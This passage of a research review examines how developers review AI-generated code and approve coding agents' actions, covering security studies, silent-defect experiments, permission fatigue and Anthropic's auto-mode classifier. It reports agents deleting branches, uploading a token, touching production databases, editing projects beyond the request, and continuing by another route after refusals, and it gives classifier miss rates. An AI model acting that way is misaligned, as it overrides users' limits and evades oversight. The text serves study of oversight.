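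The comparison between new and experienced users has problems too. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have differed from the start, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. New users also start with a setting that requires them to approve actions, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding the setting they prefer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes another option, in which a second program checks each action for danger before it runs, so actions that users don't approve by hand may still be checked.

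Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people trust it to work independently. The company also uses the results to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but outsiders can't inspect the sessions, and Claude did much of the classifying. The data show fairly convincingly that experienced users step in at different moments, but they don't show that those users supervise any better.

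### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

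This division of labour treats all decisions as equal. In the date-filter example, whether to include the last day would probably seem like a detail of execution, but it affects the totals. A user can make most of the planning decisions and still leave a decision like this to the agent without knowing it exists.

The study also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, which isn't the same as skill in programming. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow and notices the case it gets wrong. Claude took about five actions on average after a prompt from a novice and about 12 after one from an expert. Newer models can do more per prompt than those of early 2025, when small steps worked well, and an expert may be able to describe a longer task precisely enough for the agent to complete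 it.

Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for the groups from intermediate to expert. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that it had succeeded and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%.

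These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the task, but the measures of expertise and success aren't independent, because a model judged both from the same transcript. It rated users as more expert partly for what they asked Claude to verify, and someone who asks for tests is also more likely to have passing tests as evidence of success. A user whose session goes badly may look like a novice because Claude keeps correcting her. Expertise very probably helps, as it did in the smaller studies, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Sessions counted as verified successes may also contain undetected defects.

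### Do acceleration and exploration still apply?

Barke and colleagues distinguished their two modes by whether a programmer knows what to do next. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues asked whether the modes still describe work with agents. They recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used an agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, an open-source agent, on tasks such as fixing bugs in large projects. Some of the researchers worked for All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands.

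Students completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. They spent an average of 12.5 minutes on each correct solution with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. But the 12.5 minutes excludes time when the agent was working, even if the student sat and watched. Including that time, the average with the agent was 27.9 minutes. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents are good for exploration, because students could do things they otherwise couldn't, but less clearly good for speeding up work.

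The developers who asked for one or two steps of their own plan at a time were still accelerating in Barke and colleagues' sense, but with whole functions instead of single lines. They knew what each step should produce and could check the result against it. Exploration describes the students less well. Barke and colleagues' exploring programmers read several suggestions to find out how to proceed, whereas the students usually pasted in the task description and left the agent to work that out. They could finish without learning which approaches the agent had considered or why it had chosen one.

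A developer who delegates to an agent needs a goal but not a plan. Without a plan, she may have little to check the code against except her original request and the program's behavior. Among the students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the sample was so small that this could be chance. One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why.

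## Why do people accept generated code that is wrong?

A programmer without a plan of her own can still reject code that visibly fails, but she has more trouble with errors that don't show. Researchers first studied these errors through security flaws. For example, a database query that an attacker can exploit returns the same records as a safe one, so running the program won't reveal the difference.

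### Two early studies that seemed to disagree

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five small security-related tasks. Thirty-three of them could query an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex model, and everyone could search the web. On four of the tasks, fewer people wrote secure solutions with the assistant than without it:

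| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so others can verify the sender | 3% | 21% |
| Open files, but only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

For example, the program in the file-opening task had to refuse any file outside a folder called "/safedir". One participant asked the assistant for this and accepted code that checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". But a path can start there and then lead back out, so an attacker could still reach other files. The people who solved the task securely either already knew about this trick or learned of it while searching the web.

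On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Within the assistant group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more. In the file-opening task, their average trust was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 1.5 among those whose code was secure. This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because knowing about security could lead someone both to distrust the assistant and to write better code. One participant put off checking, as users of inline completion often did, and said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

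The result is often cited, but the statistical evidence for it is not conclusive. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience, the overall effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and no single task met the stricter threshold they set to account for testing several tasks.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves and easily make dangerous mistakes. Half the students had inline completion from a smaller Codex model, and they averaged slightly fewer severe security bugs per line of code than the other half.

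Sandoval and colleagues decided in advance to tolerate an increase in security bugs of up to 10%, and their main test ruled out anything larger. Later papers sometimes misreport this limit as a measured increase. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), for example, says the assistant caused 10% more security bugs.

The result depends on the measure. Students with the assistant wrote 281 lines of code on average, compared with 248 for the other students, and the extra lines lower their number of bugs per line. Their rate of severe bugs per function that passed the basic tests was about 5% higher than the other students' rate. Neither difference is large.

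The difference in tasks probably matters more. Students writing C by hand averaged about two severe bugs per function, so the assistant would have had to write very bad code to do worse. In the tasks set by Perry and colleagues, security often depended on one choice, such as which encryption library to use. If the assistant picks an unsafe library, the whole solution is insecure, whereas someone searching the web may come across a warning in the documentation. Perry and colleagues also included one task in C and found no clear difference in security on it. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headline results suggest.

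The students in the C study wrote about 60% of their group's code themselves, and 63% of the bugs came from that code. So the suggestions were about as buggy as the students' own code, but the students didn't use the time they saved to fix bugs in either.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Newer models are much better at producing working code, but the code people write with them isn't reliably more secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to do one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. In the harder task, a program had to get permission to read a user's Gmail account. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers wrote a working solution, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took an average of 23 minutes instead of 62.

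None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the easier task, all 44 developers wrote a program that opened an encrypted connection to a server, but none made it check that the server's security certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. Copilot had no significant effect on any type of security mistake.

Mousavi and colleagues had told the developers that security would be assessed, but only two developers deliberately raised it with Copilot. Afterwards, developers admitted their solution was insecure in 8 of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and 3 of the 44 done with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Overconfidence about security is therefore common even without AI, and an assistant may increase the harm mainly by helping people finish insecure programs they would otherwise have abandoned.

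GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current model would leave out the certificate check. Rates measured on generated code alone are no better as evidence, because they vary so much with the task. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a replication in which the share of insecure Copilot suggestions fell from about 37% to 27%. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) cites a test of nine models in which at least 62% of the C programs were vulnerable.

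### An agent whose mistakes pass the tests

People without specialist knowledge may miss security flaws because they have never heard of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also miss ordinary errors, which break requirements they have in front of them. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent edited the file directly, and participants could then read or change the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass automatic checks before handing in their work, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

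The researchers controlled what the agent produced:

- In two tasks, the code was correct and passed the checks.
- In two, it had a silent defect: it broke one of the written requirements but still passed.
- In two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants encountered each kind once in the first round of three tasks and once more in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had actually performed.

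Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it, so asking them how sure they were would have revealed almost nothing about whether the defect remained.

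It would have been better to ask participants how thoroughly they had checked compared with their usual standard. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, but participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

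The billing task shows what participants had to do to find and fix an error. They asked the agent for a function that added up each gym member's charges, subtracted refunds and left out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. If a member pays £40 and gets £40 back, the total should be zero, but the code gives £40. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal the error, and neither does testing a cancelled charge, because the code handles cancellations correctly. The participant has to try a refund or read the lines that deal with one. She must then realise that £40 is wrong, correct the code and test it again.

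Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In 29 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they never tested anything specific to the task. They mostly reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code. In another five, they had the wrong output in front of them but didn't recognize that it was wrong. They fixed two other defects without a targeted check. Nearly everyone did some checking. Participants didn't check more in the second round, but they improved because they chose better tests and understood the results better.

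Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people alert and a single success makes them relax again. This may be true, but the 9% figure comes from only six people and is suspiciously low. If the alertness had merely worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate among people who hadn't yet seen a failure in that round. Chance, or weaker programmers in that small group, probably accounts for part of the drop.

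The other results have limits too. Twenty-three of the 36 participants rated themselves intermediate in Python, and only seven advanced. The advanced group fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Results also depended heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 noticed that the timetable code merged classes when one started exactly as another ended. That error closely resembles the one in the date filter, whose comparison is wrong only at the end of the range.

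Detection rates at work could be higher or lower than in this study. Some participants suspected a trap after seeing their first results, and the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, which should have made them more careful than they would be with a good agent. But one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

### Why wrong code seems right

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". One of them, as Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, is that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. The programmers who learned less about Trio when an assistant wrote their code were in this position on a small scale.

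Later experiments found automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their main study, and some described this behavior. One checked the AI's work at first, then stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Another rarely looked at what a coding agent was doing unless something went wrong.

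Complacency explains why people check less, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment's results, because participants made some extra check in 65 of 71 tasks. Many seem to have struggled to think how plausible code could be wrong.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, and asked them to judge whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both.

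In one case, the function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, each once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it correctly returned a single 1, but the incorrect assertion included the repeat, so the expected result was two 1s. Only 10% of participants rejected this assertion, although 92% accepted the correct version. More experienced programmers did no better overall.

Participants took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 to reject one. They didn't have to repair anything, so the extra time went into judging the assertion. A programmer can stop checking and accept code once its parts seem to match the description, but she usually needs a case where it fails to find out that it is wrong. In a follow-up, ten programmers who thought aloud mostly worked through such cases only after they had become suspicious.

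Passing tests can keep programmers from suspecting that code is wrong. One participant using the coding agent ran the examples and the automatic checks, and assumed that the solution was correct when both passed, despite the warning in the instructions. In the study by Perry and colleagues, one person wrote tests for the message-signing code, saw them pass and handed in an insecure solution. The tests were correct for the behavior they covered, but neither person had asked what they left out. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because the new tests can repeat the agent's mistake, as in the date-filter example.

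People also say they check less when they are in a hurry. The interviews support this, but none of these experiments varied the time available, so they can't show how much time pressure matters. More time is clearly not enough by itself, since the students writing C had two weeks and still left hundreds of bugs. Some people can't judge the code however long they have. One participant in the agent experiment understood the expected output but not all of the implementation, and accepted the code after running the tests.

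### When checking less is sensible

Nobody can check everything, so an undiscovered error in code isn't always the result of a bad decision. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that when developers work with agents, practices such as skimming and relying on tests are "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations" to having too much to review.

Whether an extra check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, how likely the check is to find it, and how much harm the error would do. In an invented example, a check takes 5 minutes, one change in 20 contains an error, and the check would find 60% of those errors. If a missed error wastes an hour, the check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes on average, and the developer is right to skip it. If a missed error wastes an eight-hour working day, the check saves 14.4 minutes on average, and the developer should do it. The same developer can therefore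 reasonably read every line of a payment system and hardly any of a prototype.

Over-acceptance means accepting generated code that the developer would have rejected or changed after adequate checking. How much checking is adequate depends on the stakes. A developer who skips a check on purpose should feel less sure of the code. But most participants who missed silent defects were confident that the code met every requirement, which suggests that they thought they had checked enough.

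They had also often wasted effort on checks that had almost no chance of finding an error, such as rerunning an example that the code already handled. Some people could catch more mistakes in the same time if they knew what to check.

### Marking the doubtful parts

An editor could direct a programmer's attention by highlighting the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested highlights based on the probability that the model gives to each token (a fragment of code). They found no benefit over unmarked code in a study of 30 programmers.

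The probabilities don't measure whether the code is correct. A model may give a low probability to a function's name because a dozen other names would work equally well, and a high probability to a number that is wrong. In one example, the highlighting marked a harmless function name, while the mistake was a 1 that should have been −1.

Highlighting worked better when it marked the tokens programmers were most likely to edit. Participants finished sooner and made more targeted edits. But to predict those edits, Vasconcelos and colleagues had first asked nine other programmers to correct the same suggestions. The result shows that good highlighting could help, but not that a tool can produce it for new code.

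*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) offers a method that needs no such corrections. The model writes several versions of the code, and the method treats each as something the programmer might have wanted. It then picks one version to display and marks the parts that the others don't support.

A scoring rule determines which tokens to mark. In a simple version, an unmarked token earns 1 point if the programmer would keep it and loses 1 if she would delete it. A marked token earns 0.7 if she would keep it, because she must spend time checking it, and loses 0.3 if she would delete it, because she is ready for it to be wrong. If a share q of the versions contain the token, it scores q − (1 − q) on average when unmarked and 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) when marked, so marking is better whenever q is below 0.7. The full method also has to line up versions of different lengths and respect the structure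 of the code.

Johnson and colleagues found that comparing several generated versions of the code estimated uncertainty more accurately than token probabilities did. But if every version treats "31 March" as the first instant of that day, the versions will agree and the method will highlight nothing. A programmer who had learned to rely on the highlighting might then read the line that handles the date less carefully than before.

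### Making people predict the answer

A cognitive forcing function makes people think when they might otherwise accept an answer automatically. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests, for example, requiring reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test results. In the billing task, a reviewer might have to work out the total for a £40 charge and a £40 refund before running the code. She would then see that the code's wrong total differed from hers.

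This addresses the step at which most participants failed, because it makes them think of a specific risk. The evidence that it works comes from outside programming. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people made decisions with help from an AI. Forcing functions reduced overreliance where explanations didn't, but some overreliance remained. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forcing functions on 214 people who were reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel harder. But participants found "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose by user ratings might pick a less effective one.

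Forcing functions could easily stop working in daily use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to answer required questions with meaningless text, and that an extra step helps little if the deadline leaves no time to think. It would probably be better to ask these questions only about changes that could do serious harm.

### Explanations and evidence

Many tools explain their code in plain English, but an explanation isn't evidence that the code works. Kaufman and colleagues put comments beside some of the assertions in their experiment, and even accurate comments didn't significantly improve people's judgements. When comments left out part of what the assertion did, people judged less accurately than with accurate comments, and were more confident than with no comment.

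Asking for a security review gets more useful results, at least for some flaws. Mousavi and colleagues returned to 38 of their participants' conversations with Copilot and asked it to improve the code to follow security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 cases where the program might have used an outdated encryption standard, but only 42% of those where the program didn't check the server's name. In the Gmail task, Copilot never mentioned several of the missing protections. Developers also have to act on the advice, and one participant who asked for a security review received sensible recommendations but finished the task without following any of them.

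Asking for secure code in the original request avoids that last problem. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding by Bruni and colleagues that a short security instruction reduced vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56%. However, the developer must still remember that security matters for the task.

Dissanayake and colleagues propose that tools show what the passing checks have established and which requirements are untested. They haven't tried this, but it fits their results better than another explanation would. In the billing task, a note that no check covered refunds would have given participants the test they needed. Some would still have missed the defect, because they also had to know the right answer. Five participants had output that revealed the defect and missed it for this reason.

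## Do developers check an agent's actions as carefully as its code?

Some of a coding agent's actions leave no trace in the code, so code review can't reveal them. Suppose the agent building the date filter runs a command that empties the orders table so it can test with a clean set of orders. If the project's settings point to the company's live database, the agent has deleted real orders. The diff still shows a tidy change to a web page, and the tests pass.

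Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents among its own staff. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database.

Agents can ask for permission before they take steps like these. Approving a command is harder than reviewing a finished diff in one respect, because the developer has to predict what the command will do, often in the middle of other work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information, usually because it showed a command and not its effect on the files. For instance, a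 request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Of these careful reviewers, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance, so how carefully developers review code is a poor predictor of how closely they check actions.

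The 61% figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts a developer who approves web searches without close review the same as one who approves destructive commands that way. Across all respondents, 36% often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, and 21% did so for access to passwords or other sensitive files. Overall care in code review wasn't linked to care with any of the seven types of action, but developers who inspected diffs looked more closely at four of them, including destructive commands.

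Developers who gave agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and they weren't more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Some may watch the agent instead of reading its requests, like the experienced Claude Code users who approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

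Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give their agents more freedom may simply see more go wrong, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

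The survey also asked developers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. In testing, 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy, compared with 34% in planning, but ratings for both activities ranged from 1 to 5. Who is using an agent is therefore a better predictor of its autonomy than what it is working on. Two colleagues on the same project may have very different protection, and Wu and colleagues sensibly suggest that teams agree on permissions.

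These findings are self-reported, and people may not notice what they approve out of habit. Most respondents came through social media and referrals, nearly two-thirds lived in the United States, and strict screening reduced 583 submissions to 203. The survey also didn't cover whether respondents had approved certain actions in advance. Those who had might never have seen a prompt for them.

### How developers judge a request

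Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. Respondents may have overstated how carefully they read. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 people who used AI agents said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

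Developers mostly rely on rules of thumb. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to let an agent read than change things. This helps prevent damage but does little to protect secrets, because an agent can expose a password just by reading the file that contains it. Although 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, they can only keep to that if they know which files contain it.

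A third of respondents had also become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Some researchers want agents to use past approvals to learn which actions a user is happy to allow. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, because users may approve an action out of trust, but also because they are tired or facing a deadline.

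A permission can also be wider than the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It changed other projects too, without exceeding its permissions. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent stopped asking and continued by a different route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Clicking "Deny" doesn't specify whether the developer is rejecting the method or the goal itself.

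### Why Anthropic stopped asking by default

Anthropic calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". Claude Code users were accepting 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode, an alternative to approving each action. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. The number of people who had opted out of the prompts is more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

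On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's documentation now gives it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, though users and companies can change this. A second model, called the classifier, takes over most of the approving. It works roughly as follows:

1. Claude can read files and edit most files in the project without a check, partly because the developer can undo the edits.
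2. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network access, go to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its way to an approval.
3. A quick first pass lets through whatever looks safe, and a slower second pass reasons about the rest.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer gets prompts again.

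Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so developers lose another chance to object. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

### The test behind the change

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

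Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped the command, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a person, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone, because people approved nearly everything.

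Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This supports the idea of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have had little reason to care, since they were paid to work in someone else's test environment. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work.

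The classifier also doesn't seem to block nearly everything, at least at Anthropic, where an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. If it did, the comparison would mean little.

People have done much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of these. The prompts described each action in plain language, so nobody had to interpret a command.

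Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a prompt should show. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, and several steps later asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and only the history reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

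| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

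The last improvement could be due to chance, but giving people more of the relevant facts seems to have helped a lot. The same benefit would be hard to get in daily work. A developer who spent 33 seconds on each of 100 prompts would spend 55 minutes on them. Participants also had good reason to stay suspicious, because half of the requests in this experiment and more than a third in Yan's were unsafe. Anthropic's test had one unsafe request per session.

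Anthropic's evidence comes from real use but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, and a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

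### What the classifier misses

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its results, so they need outside checks, and it commissioned some. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But these attacks are more malicious than the mistakes an agent makes while trying to help, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work.

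An earlier test, which came closer to those mistakes, used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Someone who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic concedes that for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

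Independent researchers found many more misses when the user's limits were unclear. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on operations tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove out-of-date experiment files from a range of tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved this. Claude Code's checker allowed 54% of its agent's out-of-scope actions (13 of 24), Qwen Code's allowed 80% and Codex's allowed 93%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the actions the user had authorised.

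This is consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's test, because the commands in that test were clearly dangerous, while these actions would have been fine with different instructions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model for the checker didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of these actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

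Stating the limits explicitly helped the agents even more. In 384 new runs with this change, none of the three agents proposed an action outside the limits. But the limits came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct. A developer writing them for a real project would probably forget some.

A person's one advantage over the classifier here is that she usually knows whose files she meant. She can use that knowledge only if she reads the request and it shows who owns the files. This is the best argument for keeping some prompts, but they would have to be few and informative.

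### Who is responsible for an automatic approval?

If a developer approves a command that deletes a database, it is clear who gave permission. In auto mode, the agent chooses the command and Anthropic's classifier allows it, and the developer may not know about either decision. She may not have chosen the mode herself. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automated reviewers that gave them little insight or control.

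This objection is serious, but the old arrangement wasn't much better. A developer who approves a command without reading it takes the blame for it without making it safer. Users' sense of control is also a poor guide. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under three systems, although one system let through clearly more of the unwanted actions.

Records of an agent's actions would help people work out afterwards what happened and who allowed it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting log of the agent's activity. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited agents' actions.

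Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Developers must therefore notice when their work has become sensitive and change the mode themselves. They may not do this reliably, since those in the survey who worked on safety-critical systems were more likely than others to approve most types of action without close review.

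### Sandboxes, undo and plans

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so it doesn't depend on anyone judging the action correctly. If the date-filter agent has only a copy of the database and no password for the real one, emptying the orders table does no lasting harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic says its engineers now put most of their effort into this kind of containment because "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate".

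But someone has to set the sandbox up correctly, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, and change its settings whenever the agent needs something outside it. A sandbox also doesn't prevent actions inside it that the user didn't want. The agent that changed several projects in one workspace could still have done so in a sandbox covering that workspace.

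Some mistakes will get through, but they do less harm if they can be undone. Under Horvitz's rule for when to act, the agent can then reasonably act with less certainty. Version control already makes most edits to code reversible, and backups can do the same for databases. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, 19% of responses mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes. Leaks of secrets can't be undone, though. A developer can replace a leaked password, but people who saw a customer's data will still know it.

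People could also set rules in advance, but those rules may leave most decisions for later. One group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They stopped about 40% of the unwanted actions overall, compared with 60% among people who reviewed each action individually.

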